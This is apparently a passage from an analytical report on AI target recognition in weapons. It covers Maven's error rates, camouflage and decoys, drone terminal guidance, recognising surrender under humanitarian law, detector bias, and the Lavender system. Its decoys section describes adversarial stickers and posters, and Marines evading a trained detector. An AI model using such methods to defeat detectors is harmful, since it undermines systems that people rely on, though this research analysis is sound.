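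US forces responded by collecting more satellite images, including some of the long columns of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv, and asking the suppliers to retrain their models. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson describes staff calling Microsoft and Amazon to get better models overnight. The scores started to recover. This is good evidence that much of the original drop came from distribution shift, because retraining could not have helped if the images had lacked the necessary information. By May 2022 the 18th Airborne Corps was often passing possible targets to Ukraine, and on its busiest day it passed on 267.

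But retraining took time, and Manson points out that the delay could be decisive in the opening days of a war. It also required enemy tanks to photograph. *Point, click, destroy* mentions that a single model might need 10,000 accurately labelled images. Of more than 1,500 models in 2021 and 2022, the military selected only about two dozen for use in Ukraine.

No newer overall recognition rate seems to be public. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, reports that Maven's performance has improved dramatically since exercises in 2023 and 2024, but its evidence concerns speed and staffing. The system helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, but a count of strikes doesn't measure how many of the targets were correct.

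*Point, click, destroy* also reports that long after Maven went into service in Ukraine, it was still making ten false detections for every square kilometre it examined. At that rate, it would make 1,000 in an area ten kilometres by ten. Analysts can reject most of them, given enough time, but an autonomous weapon searching the same area would have to reject them by itself.

### Decoys, camouflage and altered appearance

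Snow and jungle interfere with recognition, and enemies also interfere with it deliberately. Article 37 of Additional Protocol I expressly allows camouflage and decoys, so every attacker has to expect them.

Ordinary camouflage may be the biggest practical obstacle in Ukraine. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, says in an Air Force Times article that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of the targets, "because they are all still camouflaged". He considers it effective in large offensives, where vehicles are out in the open. Missed tanks don't directly harm civilians, but an army missing that many targets will be tempted to lower the confidence threshold, and the weapon will then flag more civilian vehicles as well.

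Unusual behaviour can also defeat a detector. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes on military technology, recounts a trial by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Engineers spent six days training a system to detect Marines walking around it, then asked eight Marines to approach it undetected. All eight succeeded by moving or disguising themselves in ways the training footage did not include. A human sentry would have spotted them easily. The trial was small and informal and tested an early system, and a few more days of footage might have taught it to detect those particular tricks.

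A subtler kind of deception uses patterns that look harmless to people but cause large errors in a network. In a classic physical test, described in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and filmed it from a moving car. The network classified it as a different sign in 84.8% of the video frames, although a driver would still have recognised it.

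It is much less clear how far such effects carry over to other systems. *Standard Detectors Aren't (Currently) Fooled by Physical Adversarial Stop Signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017) tested two standard object detectors on footage of signs altered in this way and found that the signs did not fool them. Eykholt and colleagues then designed a poster to fool one of those detectors (*Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, 2018). Outdoors, that detector missed the sign in 72.5% of frames, and a detector the poster was not designed for missed it in 40.2%. Wu, Lim and colleagues tested posters and clothing meant to hide people from detectors (*Making an Invisibility Cloak*, 2020). They also found that the effects carried over between detectors and into the physical world, but less reliably than with simpler classifiers.

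An enemy who does not know which software a weapon uses therefore cannot rely on such a pattern, though capturing a working drone would improve the odds. The experiments used everyday objects, short distances and detectors that are now old, so they show that the weakness exists but not how often it would matter against a current weapon.

Decoys are a much older method, and they fool people as well. In August 2022 the *Washington Post* reported that Ukraine had built wooden copies of US rocket launchers. Russian drone operators mistook them for real ones and sent their positions to ships in the Black Sea, which fired at least ten cruise missiles at the decoys, according to Ukrainian officials. The risk of being fooled by decoys is therefore a poor reason on its own to prefer a human operator. But a mistake spreads faster among machines. A thousand drones running the same software are likely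 to make the same mistake until somebody updates them, whereas one human crew may learn to recognise a wooden launcher even while another keeps firing at it.

Armies also change their equipment. Shelby Pierson, a former director for analysis at the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, warns of this in *Sensing the Threat* (2026), a paper that is otherwise very optimistic about the technology. Pierson explains that for general analysis it is often enough to know that an object is a tank or a truck, but targeting may require distinguishing a T-72 tank from a T-90. Models trained on a fixed set of images can quickly go out of date as the enemy modifies vehicles and adopts new camouflage. Pentagon approval procedures make this worse because they freeze a model at the version that passed.

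### Evidence that robustness is improving

Pierson mainly argues that image recognition is now mature and that US agencies are too slow to adopt it. Several developments support at least part of this argument.

Training sets have grown. Hale (2026), in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*, reports that the company Enabled Intelligence plans to train targeting models on 500,000 hours of footage from the war in Ukraine. Such footage contains the smoke, netting, wreckage and poor video that earlier collections lacked. Yang and colleagues' detector scored highly on nine outside benchmarks, which suggests that a large and varied collection can make a detector less dependent on any one set of images. But the Ukraine footage shows the terrain, seasons and equipment of a single war, and a model trained on it may do no better over the Philippines than Maven's early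 models did.

More data has improved the US military's recognition of Chinese ships, but only up to a point. Since 2023 the military has gathered an enormous number of images from boats, ports and infrared cameras, and the team was able to show the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff that its software could recognise a Chinese destroyer. Yet Manson told The Wire China that accuracy was still not where anyone would want it, and that a drop of spray on the lens could interrupt tracking on a drone boat with only one camera. She also reports, in the interview with Bateman, that automatic target recognition on board US drones "has not been successful". This was partly because suppliers delivered software late and the military had trouble fitting it to many kinds of drone.

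Combining sensors helps when they fail for different reasons. A thermal camera works in the dark, radar works through cloud, and a wooden decoy launcher has no warm engine unless somebody adds a heat source. The weapon in the earlier example recognised 95% of military vehicles and wrongly flagged 2% of civilian ones on a road where 100 of 10,000 vehicles were military. If a second sensor performed equally well, made its errors independently and had to detect the same target before a strike, the weapon would find about 90 military vehicles instead of 95. It would wrongly flag about 4 civilian vehicles instead of 198, raising its precision from 32% to about 96%.

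In practice, different sensors would make some of the same errors. Snow can both hide a vehicle's outline and cool its bodywork, and a farmer's truck of the same model the army uses has the right shape, heat and radar reflection. An extra sensor is most useful for preventing mistakes about rocks, shadows and cheap decoys, and least useful for protecting civilian vehicles that physically resemble the target, which are the ones most at risk.

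Another approach is to use general vision-language models, which developers train on vast numbers of captioned pictures. A user can then describe an object in words instead of supplying thousands of labelled examples. Pierson argues that these models have already reduced the need for specially labelled data and cope better with new sensors and surroundings. Alblas and colleagues' results are consistent with that. Their model had no training on the war but still did well on two of the three Ukrainian videos, although its accuracy on the third was only about half as high.

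Machine detection can also protect people whom analysts overlook. During preparations for one US drone strike, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view. When the Maven team later ran its software on the same video, it detected the man in less than a second. This is a single case, and the software only had to find a person, not judge whether he was a civilian. But a weapon or planning system that holds fire whenever it detects an unexpected person can benefit from this ability even if it classifies poorly.

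### Hitting a target and choosing one

The most impressive success rates come from machine-guided drones in Ukraine. Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, reported that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that successfully engaged their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80% (quoted in Breaking Defense, 2025). If a machine could choose targets with that success rate, it would do much better than Maven's 60%.

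The figure, though, measures how often drones hit their targets, regardless of whether a person or software chose them. A small attack drone normally depends on a pilot who watches its video and steers it by radio, and jamming often cuts that link in the last part of the flight. With terminal guidance, the pilot picks out a vehicle on the screen, and software then tracks it and steers the drone into it even if the link fails. Bondar attributes the improvement to removing the need for constant manual control and stable communications.

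Bondar's CSIS report, *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, describes AI in the war as improving certain functions without making whole systems autonomous. Russia has taken a similar approach. The developers of its Tyuvik drone said publicly that it strikes by itself after an operator has determined the target, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. Such a drone is therefore not an autonomous weapon.

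Terminal guidance has spread fast. Trench Art, a military affairs publication, dates its large-scale use to 2025 on short-range Ukrainian drones and to 2026 on longer-range fixed-wing drones. One newer type, the Hornet, supposedly has a success rate above 80%, but that figure deserves little weight because Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* traces it to a Russian Telegram channel. Soldiers' opinions also vary, and one Ukrainian pilot told Euromaidan Press that the AI targeting tried by his unit was "raw, unfinished tech" and coped badly with a vehicle driving over rough ground.

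Choosing the right target and hitting it need separate figures. Suppose an army launches 100 drones that choose their own targets, and 60 choose a military vehicle and 40 a civilian one. If only 20% of the drones hit what they aim at, they destroy 12 military vehicles and 8 civilian ones. If better guidance raises the hit rate to 80% while the software that chooses the targets stays the same, they destroy 48 military vehicles and 32 civilian ones. Both military and civilian losses are four times as high, and 40% of the vehicles destroyed are still civilian.

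Terminal guidance is evidence that machines can make attacks more precise once a person has chosen the target correctly. If the target is a tank, a drone that reaches it is safer for people nearby than one that loses its signal and crashes into a house.

The boundary between the two tasks is also becoming less clear. Software in Ukraine's long-range drones compares the ground with satellite images to navigate, then analyses live video near the end of the flight to identify military equipment, according to a ministry account in *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (Euromaidan Press, 2026). A Ukrainian operator told Radio Svoboda that the software could detect a target a kilometre away and mark it with a square when the operator might not see it at all (quoted in Martyshchenko, *Found It, Hit It, Now Without an Operator*). An operator who approves a square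 without being able to make out the object has formally chosen the target but relied on the machine to recognise it.

Some drones now also seem to choose their own targets. In August 2026, *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reported that Ukrainian investigators had found an Nvidia computer module with unencrypted object-recognition software in the wreckage of one such drone. Two months later, *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reported that both sides were using AI-powered drones and that President Zelenskyy expected AI might lead decisions on the battlefield as early as 2027. The Ukrainian companies interviewed for the Air Force Times article said they still leave the final decision to an operator, which Matviyuk said was because of the danger to civilians. Neither army is known to have published how often its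 drones choose the right target without an operator.

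## Can a machine tell a fighter from a civilian?

Detecting tanks is easier than picking out enemy fighters, because a tank's shape usually indicates its legal status, while a person's appearance often doesn't. A soldier asleep in a tent is a lawful target and a soldier lying unconscious beside it is not, although an overhead camera might record much the same picture. The law protects people according to their status, conduct and sometimes intentions, none of which is necessarily visible.

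For soldiers, the main rule is Article 41 of Additional Protocol I, which protects anyone whom the attacker recognises, or should recognise in the circumstances, as hors de combat (out of the fight). People who surrender must clearly express their intention to do so. Wounds or sickness count only if they leave a person unable to defend themselves. Anyone who commits a hostile act or tries to escape loses the protection. For civilians, the question is whether they are taking a direct part in the fighting, which depends on what they are doing and for whose benefit.

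### Four hard cases

The ICRC gives the example of a soldier with a rifle who is either laying it down to surrender or about to shoulder it and shoot. A camera could record the soldier's posture and how the soldier and rifle move, but the two actions may look alike in the data. Another two seconds of video would often show where the rifle ends up. Whoever decides would still have to work out what the soldier means by the gesture, because soldiers also put rifles down to lift a stretcher or load a mortar, and states disagree about what counts as surrender. Belgium and France treat a white flag as a sign of surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a request to talk.

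A wounded fighter may lie still, wave incoherently from pain or crawl towards the enemy's lines to get medical care. A thermal camera could register the fighter's body heat, position and movements, but it would not directly measure whether they can still fight. Crawling towards help looks much like crawling into an attack, and lying still is just as ambiguous. In drone images that Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues (2023) collected from YouTube for *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem*, some of the soldiers on the ground are wounded or dead and others are hiding. A soldier waiting in ambush is a lawful target, and so is a wounded one who keeps shooting. The attacker therefore needs to know how badly hurt the person is and whether they are still fighting, and either can change within seconds.

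In the third case, a civilian steals weapons from a military base. Video could show a person loading crates into a van, and perhaps the markings on the crates. If the thief wants to sell the weapons for personal gain, the ICRC considers the thief protected from attack. If the aim is to help the enemy, the theft counts as direct participation, and the thief is a lawful target while it lasts. The video would be the same in both cases, and the evidence of the thief's aim would be in a phone call, a payment or the history of the van. Even a detector that never mistook a civilian for a soldier would not help, because the thief is a civilian either way.

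The fourth case is a hotel in a contested town. Enemy troops slept there last week, the attacker's own troops have used it since, and displaced families live upstairs. Sensors could detect the vehicles outside, the heat in the rooms and any radio signals. To decide whether the hotel is a military objective, the attacker must know who is using it today, what that use contributes to the enemy's operations and what military advantage destroying it would bring. If enemy troops have moved back in, the hotel can be a military objective even with the families inside, but the expected harm to them counts in the proportionality assessment. If the troops have left but plan to return, the hotel might qualify because of its purpose, but the attacker would need evidence of the enemy's plans.

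### Targets with a stable legal status

In its October 2025 position paper, the ICRC argues that nobody can fully reduce judgements in cases like these to a formula, so attackers should use autonomous weapons only against targets whose legal classification will probably stay the same between activation and strike. In practice, this means military objectives by nature, such as tanks and warships. The ICRC wants a treaty to impose that limit and to ban autonomous weapons designed or used to attack people.

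The position combines an argument about recognition with one about time. First, people show they are protected in more ways than any profile can list. Second, a soldier who was fighting when the commander activated the weapon may have surrendered an hour later. A machine that recognised every surrender would resolve the first problem, but it would resolve the second only if the law allowed the commander to rely on the machine's assessment. The ICRC denies that the law allows this.

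Article 40 prohibits denial of quarter, which means fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. The ICRC argues that a weapon aimed at people may breach this rule if it cannot recognise a clear surrender or a defenceless enemy and hold fire. The ICRC says this depends on how the attacker uses the weapon, and considers the argument strongest for swarms and other large-scale use, where repeated strikes on people already out of the fight are to be expected.

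Artillery complicates this argument, because a gun crew firing from 20 km away can't see raised hands either, and nobody regards every barrage as a denial of quarter. But the gunners aim at a place where someone has reported enemy forces. A swarm that searches for human bodies may target people who have stopped fighting, because they are lying in the open or walking with their hands up.

Limiting the weapons to military objects does not fully solve the problem of surrender either. A tank remains a military objective whatever its crew does, but the crew can surrender.

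### What surrender requires

The philosopher Robert Sparrow made the first detailed study of this problem. In *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015), he accepts that machines can distinguish a tank from a car, and suggests that they might find enemy troops by looking for a body-sized heat source within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm. This rule would also pick out an armed police officer, or a soldier who has just dropped a rifle at their feet.

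Surrender is harder to recognise because it requires recognising intentions. According to Sparrow, people who surrender intend to stop fighting and submit to the enemy's control. They also intend the enemy to notice this, and they intend their signal to be so clear that the enemy could not reasonably miss it. These signals vary between countries and types of unit, so a list of gestures is not enough to identify surrender.

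Enemy soldiers may also fake surrender. Doing so in order to attack is perfidy, a war crime. If a weapon spares everyone who raises their hands, soldiers can raise theirs until it has flown away and then go back to shooting. A weapon that tries to detect fake surrenders will sometimes kill people who are really surrendering. The weapon also cannot take prisoners. Sparrow thinks soldiers who surrender to a machine might be entitled to rejoin the fight if nobody comes to collect them within a reasonable time, which would make every surrender to a machine look suspicious.

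When few soldiers are surrendering, even a fairly accurate weapon can spare more soldiers by mistake than it spares correctly. Suppose it encounters 1,000 enemy soldiers, 20 of whom are trying to surrender. It recognises 95% of real surrenders and mistakes 5% of the other soldiers for surrendering ones. It spares 19 of the 20, but also 49 soldiers who are still fighting, so about 72% of those it spares have not surrendered. The commander then has a strong reason to ask for a stricter setting, which would cause the weapon to kill more of the soldiers who are trying to surrender.

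Sparrow offers three possible standards for how good the machine would have to be: the actual record of human soldiers, what we can reasonably expect of soldiers who make a proper effort, or near perfection. Someone who wants only to reduce deaths should accept the first, but someone who thinks that each surrendering soldier is owed a proper effort will want at least the second. Sparrow doesn't choose among them, but the choice determines what a test of the machine would have to show.

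Several proposed solutions work only partly. A weapon could attack only troops who are firing, since they have clearly not surrendered, but the enemy would learn to stop firing whenever the weapon came near. Soldiers could carry radio beacons that signal surrender, but militias are unlikely to have them, and a soldier who had lost a beacon could not surrender unless the weapon also recognised the older signals.

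Sparrow sees more promise in restricting the weapons to certain kinds of warfare. Tank crews usually surrender by turning the turret backwards, opening the hatches and climbing out. Warships surrender using flags and lights. Machines could plausibly learn to recognise these signals. Aircraft have no widely agreed way to surrender in air combat.

A target may also surrender after a weapon is launched. A heavy torpedo may run for about forty minutes, and if the target ship surrenders in that time, Sparrow calls the result a tragedy and not a war crime, because the person who fired had checked that ship. A weapon that searches a wide area for days is different, because nobody has checked whether the particular target has surrendered. Sparrow argues that whether using such a weapon amounts to denying quarter depends on whether the rule requires attackers to safeguard the chance to surrender or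 only forbids them to take it away deliberately.

In 2015 Sparrow thought that even the best systems could not robustly recognise objects in real time from a moving platform. Detectors can now do this in many conditions, so that part of the analysis is out of date. The difficulties of judging intention and detecting pretence do not depend on his claim about object recognition.

### The case for judging the weapon in its setting

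In *Out of the Loop* (2013), Schmitt and Thurnher, two military lawyers then at the US Naval War College, argue that a weapon can be lawful even if it cannot distinguish civilians from fighters. They separate the legality of a weapon from the legality of a particular use. Iraq's Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War were too inaccurate to fire lawfully at cities, but Iraq could lawfully have fired them at troops in open desert. Similarly, an autonomous weapon that cannot recognise civilians at all could lawfully attack a tank formation in remote desert or warships far from shipping routes, because no civilians would be there.

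They also argue that the law may not require more of autonomous weapons than of weapons people operate. Pilots already fire at aircraft beyond visual range, where they cannot see anyone's expression. Sensors can also give a weapon more than a single image to rely on, since they can measure an object's speed and material, intercept its communications and track it for a long time before a strike.

More recent work develops this position. In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, Wood (2026) argues that critics misunderstand the principle of distinction, define autonomous weapons too broadly and ignore how armies develop and deploy them. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* objects that critics treat reliability as a simple measure, and the arithmetic of base rates supports that objection.

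This reply refutes the claim that no autonomous weapon can comply with distinction, but it is a much weaker defence of weapons aimed at people in towns. Schmitt and Thurnher accept that an anti-personnel weapon designed for cities is unlawful in itself if it cannot tell civilians from combatants. They add that a weapon without this ability must be limited to a set area, and arguably a set time, because few places stay empty of civilians for ever. Their practical advice for existing technology is therefore close to the ICRC's, although they oppose a ban. Keeping a weapon to areas without civilians would still not protect wounded or surrendering soldiers there.

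### Software that only holds fire

Another proposal, in Scholz and Galliott's *AI in Weapons*, is "minimally-just" software whose only task is to prevent attacks on protected symbols, protected sites and people signalling surrender. A person chooses the attack, and the software can stop it but doesn't have to establish that anyone is a lawful target. Galliott and Scholz point out that a short list of fixed prohibitions leaves the system with less to interpret.

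Software that stops a strike when it detects a protective symbol is attractive because its errors should add little danger to protected sites. Suppose a crew mistakes a field hospital for a barracks. If the software detects the red cross on the roof, it stops the strike. If it misses the cross, the hospital is no worse off than without the software, provided the crew hasn't become careless by relying on it. If the software sees a red cross where there is none, it spares a lawful target and the army loses an opportunity. An enemy could exploit the software by painting red crosses on barracks. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (Devitt, Scholz and colleagues, 2021) suggests new legal restrictions against such deception.

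But the same software gives far less protection if the weapon chooses its own targets. Most civilians wear no emblem and make no gesture of surrender, so a weapon that may attack anyone who shows no protective sign would reverse the presumption that a person whose status is in doubt is a civilian. The proposal is a good reason to add such software to weapons that people aim, but it does little to justify letting weapons select people to attack.

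Hinck and colleagues, at the German armed forces' staff college and their university in Hamburg, suggest fitting every portable weapon with a radio tag and treating people as protected by default unless they carry a tagged weapon. Manufacturers everywhere would have to take part, and armies would have to tag all existing weapons. Even then, a tag would show where a rifle is but not whether the person holding it is surrendering, and fighters would have a motive to remove it.

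### What current models can do, and what tests exist

Multimodal models, such as the vision-language models already tried on footage from Ukraine, weaken one of the ICRC's arguments. The designer of a traditional target profile has to specify the signs of surrender in advance, but a multimodal model can describe a scene, such as "a man is walking away from a rifle with his hands raised", without anyone having written a rule for it. It can also take in written intelligence about the area or an explanation of how local forces surrender. People also recognise surrender without a numerical formula, so the lack of one doesn't prove that a trained model must fail.

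General tests support some optimism. *VLURes* (Atuhurra, Ali and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on eight tasks that combine images and text. The best, OpenAI's GPT-4o, reached 90.8% accuracy and trailed people by 6.7%. *Zero-Shot Scene Understanding for Automatic Target Recognition Using Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4o scored between 58 and 63 on one dataset of target recognition scenes, depending on how the researchers posed the question. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4o, so these scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. Neither study tested whether a model could judge a person's legal status.

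A model may also describe an image well by relying on what usually appears together in pictures. Lin, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?*, note that ordinary tests let models score well this way, and built a set of images that break common expectations. In war, most pictures of a uniformed man holding a rifle show someone who is fighting or ready to fight, so a model that relies on such associations could misjudge a man holding his rifle over his head to surrender.

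The small size of the models is another obstacle. CSIS reports that Ukrainian companies train small models on small datasets because their drones carry cheap chips with little computing power. A large model could run on a distant server, but only while the drone's radio link survived jamming.

Few direct tests exist of whether machines can recognise surrender, wounds or protective emblems, and published error rates are hard to find. Devitt and colleagues show sample images in which a standard detector marks red crosses on tents and trucks. Images from Australian trials show it marking a person with a white flag, another with their hands behind their head, and two people with raised hands standing apart from an AK-47. The samples show that detection is possible, but not how often the software misses a surrender or reports one that isn't there.

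Unmanned Systems Technology's *Teal 2 Drone Now with AI Computer Vision Capabilities* (2023) relays two companies' statement that software had recognised targets in thermal video from a night flight and could identify people and weapons in the dark. The article gives no error rates. Hinck and colleagues propose using pose estimation to classify people's condition from their posture, but report no test of it.

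A useful test would need video of real and feigned surrenders, wounded soldiers, and soldiers lying in ambush, filmed from realistic distances by day and night, and would need to count both false positives and false negatives. Until someone publishes such a test, claims that machines can or cannot recognise surrender rest mostly on argument.

### Perception, missing information or legal judgement

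Some of the difficulties in the four cases are failures of perception, and only these are limits of recognition technology. The rifle may cover too few pixels, or a red cross in ordinary paint may not show up in an infrared image, as Devitt and colleagues warn. Better cameras, more training and emblems visible in infrared can help.

Other difficulties come from missing information. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ray Ramos (2026), who led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, describes a child crouching at a roadside who might be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. He uses the example to argue that machines calculate while soldiers use judgment. But if the video doesn't show the child's hands, neither a machine nor a person watching it can see what they are doing. A soldier on the spot may be able to shout, move to a better position or wait, and an analyst may know that the child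 lives in the next house. A person who only approves strikes from a screen can do none of this and may have no more information than the software. When information is missing, the sensible response is to find out more or hold fire, whether a person or a machine is making the decision.

Legal judgement can be difficult even when all the facts are known. Suppose a weapons thief sells the weapons to anyone who pays, and knows that half the buyers fight for the enemy. Lawyers could accept these facts and still disagree about whether the thief is taking a direct part in the fighting.

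## Do the errors fall more heavily on some people?

The error rates given so far are averages, and a system can be wrong much more often than average about a particular group of people. The risk is highest for civilians who resemble fighters in whatever the system measures, such as a shepherd with a rifle, a policeman or a fighter's brother. Researchers call it bias when errors fall unevenly by sex, age, ethnicity or home district. Bias matters for human control because a commander who knows only the average does not know the error rate for the people who live where the weapon will be used.

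### How a system comes to treat two groups differently

In a 2024 background paper on military AI, Blanchard and Bruun of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) distinguish three main sources of bias: society, data processing and algorithm development, and the way people use the system.

Suppose an army trains software to pick out fighters in a region of towns and hill pastures. Most of the training footage comes from the towns, so the software learns little about how herders normally behave. The labels that mark people as fighters in the training data probably come from intelligence files, which record whom the army suspected. If the army has watched one valley for years, its files hold more names from there, and the software learns to treat living in that valley as a sign of being a fighter. The army then watches the valley more closely and adds still more names.

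Deleting home addresses from the data may not help, because surnames and phone masts also reveal where people live. Other features can stand in for sex or age in the same way. Sometimes people build a biased assumption into the system directly. SIPRI gives the example of treating men of a certain age in a specific location as lawful targets, a practice scholars have studied in US drone warfare.

Even with good data, a single threshold can suit one group and not another. Herders sleep outdoors, move at night and carry rifles to protect their animals, so they score higher than townspeople. Suppose the region has 9,000 townspeople and 1,000 herders, and 1% of each group are fighters. The software finds 90% of the fighters in each group, but wrongly flags 1% of civilian townspeople and 8% of civilian herders.

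| Group | Fighters | Fighters found | Civilians | Civilians wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Townspeople | 90 | 81 | 8,910 | about 89 | 52% |
| Herders | 10 | 9 | 990 | about 79 | 90% |

The software classifies about 98% of the 10,000 people correctly, but herders make up a tenth of the population and nearly half of the civilians wrongly flagged. A commander who relied on the average would expect the software to flag 1.7% of civilians by mistake, but in the pastures the figure would be almost five times as high. With a higher threshold for herders, the software would miss more of the fighters among them, and it would first have to identify who is a herder.

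### Face recognition

The best measurements of unequal error come from face recognition, because testers know who is in each photograph. The software scores how similar two photographs are and reports a match if the score is above a threshold.

In 2018 the *Gender Shades* study found that software for guessing a person's sex from their face did much worse on dark-skinned women than on light-skinned men. A year later the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a much larger test of face recognition itself, using 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people, and it has continued to test new software since.

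The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) summarises the newer results in *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026). With the top-performing software as of March 2025, the false-match rate was about 1 in 50 comparisons for West African women over 65 and about 1 in 15,000 for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50, a 358-fold difference. Across the ten best systems, the average false-match rate was about 23 times as high for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans, 4.6 times as high for women as for men, and 2.9 times as high for people over 65 as for those aged 20 to 35. Failures to match two photographs of the same person varied much less between groups.

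The cause resembles the one in the herder example. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, which describes the tests, an algorithm can give one group higher or lower similarity scores than another if its training data included too few people from that group. NIST sets a single threshold for each algorithm, so a group with higher scores gets more false matches.

The 358-fold gap is the least certain of these figures because it compares the two most extreme groups, each with less data than the broader groups. FAS adds that cameras and lighting may differ between countries, and that a visa photograph filed under the wrong name can look like a false match. The chief scientist of a leading face recognition company told FAS that in practice the gap between racial groups is about 1.5-fold.

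The software has become far more accurate, but the gaps between groups have not closed at the same pace. Some companies have greatly reduced their gaps since 2018, while others' have grown. Biometric Update reported in May 2026 that disparities are also falling among the newest entries in NIST's tests of a related technology, software that estimates age from a face. Better data probably explains some of the progress. Algorithms developed in East Asia do better on East Asian faces and Western ones do better on white faces, which suggests that algorithms work best on the kinds of people they were trained on. But balancing the number of images from each group is not enough. One collection with equal numbers from four groups showed Asian and Indian faces at a larger size than the rest.

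### Pedestrian detectors

Detecting pedestrians for self-driving cars is closer to what a weapon's camera does, because the software has to find a body in a street scene. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested eight detectors on four collections of street images in which they had labelled people's sex and apparent age. On average, the detectors missed 43.9% of children and 23.8% of adults. They did significantly worse on children in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and collection, so the result does not depend on a single collection, though the images contained only 591 children.

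Even the more accurate detectors missed children more often than adults. Faster R-CNN, one of the two best in the test, missed 5.2% of adults and 26.1% of children. Miss rates rose at night for both groups, averaging 37.7% for adults and 63.2% for children.

Li and colleagues found no significant average difference by sex or skin tone, but at night the detectors missed 36.6% of women and 33.2% of men. Three of the eight detectors missed light-skinned people significantly more often than dark-skinned people, the opposite of what one might expect from the face recognition results.

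The most likely reason detectors miss children more often is size, since a small body covers fewer pixels. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) found the same gap in all 24 of the top methods it tested and suggests two other reasons: children appear less often in street photographs, partly because they are at school, and they run, play and bend down more than adults. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) compared eight detectors on people with different leg and arm positions, body orientations and hidden joints, and found that posture also affects which people the detectors miss.

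### What carries over to weapons

These studies count people the software failed to detect, and the effect of a miss on a civilian depends on how the software is used. A child is safer if missed by a weapon searching for people to attack, but loses protection if missed by software that counts civilians before a strike or stops the strike when somebody walks into view. At the average miss rates in Li and colleagues' study, software would detect about eight of ten adults and six of ten children in a courtyard. A commander relying on that count would underestimate the harm to children more than the harm to adults.

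Smaller people should also be harder to detect with thermal cameras and other imaging sensors, because they fill fewer pixels in those images too, but the size of the gap may differ. Height makes little difference to a camera looking straight down, and at long range a detector may miss everybody. Li and colleagues also tested detectors only on people at least 50 pixels tall and mostly in plain view, an easier task than a drone often has.

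The face recognition ratios apply to far fewer weapons. A thermal camera does not record skin colour, and a munition designed to find trucks does not need to recognise faces. The ratios matter more where an army identifies people by face, as Israel reportedly does at checkpoints in Gaza, according to the Lieber Institute at West Point. Even there, poor light and uncooperative subjects would change the ratios, and FAS cites some evidence that gaps between groups widen as the task gets harder.

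The problem with thresholds carries over to any system that scores people, including one with no camera.

### Lavender

The most detailed public account of such a system in war concerns Lavender, a decision support system that rated people using surveillance data. The Israeli military reportedly used it in Gaza to find suspected militants. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI targeting.

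According to them, the software analysed data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and rated almost everyone from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. People above a threshold became potential targets. At its peak the list held about 37,000 people.

The features Lavender used are not public. The examples people usually quote are being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing addresses often. They come from a 2021 book in which the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a similar "target machine". If Lavender used these features, the war would have made civilians look more suspicious, because people who flee their homes change address and often lose or swap phones.

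One source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender objected to labelling employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, including civil defence workers, as militants in the training data. Software trained on those labels would treat communicating like a rescue worker as a sign of being a militant. The officers said Lavender did sometimes flag police and civil defence workers, militants' relatives, people with the same name and nickname as a militant, and people using a phone that had once belonged to one.

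In a 2023 lecture, Unit 8200's head of data science described software that learns from a set of known militants and a much larger set of unlabeled people. Human Rights Watch (2024) believes this was Lavender or a tool built on the same technology. The method is useful when an army has a list of suspects but no list of confirmed civilians. But Human Rights Watch found that without a list of civilians, developers cannot directly measure how often the software flags a civilian by mistake, or whether it does so more often in one group than another.

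The error rate of about 10% comes from a manual check. Roughly two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked and judged that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The officers said the army then approved sweeping use of the list. The 10% is the share of marked people who were wrongly marked, and it doesn't measure how many militants the software missed. If that rate held for all 37,000 people marked, about 3,700 were on the list by mistake. Because of the base-rate problem, this would happen even though fewer than two in every thousand of Gaza's other residents were wrongly marked.

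Two things suggest the true figure was higher. A senior officer, identified only as B., said that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold", and a lower threshold normally produces more mistakes. The sample check may also have missed errors, because it tested for affiliation with Hamas. If the staff used the same loose definition as the training data, they would have counted a civil defence worker as a correct result.

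The officers described a brief review of suspected junior militants. B. spent about 20 seconds on each and handled dozens a day, checking only that the target was a man, for example by listening to the voice. The reasoning was that the armed groups' military wings have no women, so a woman on the list had to be a mistake. This check could not catch a man marked by mistake. If the software's errors were spread evenly between the sexes, about one wrongly marked man stayed on the list for every woman the check removed. B. said most mistakes arose when a militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man.

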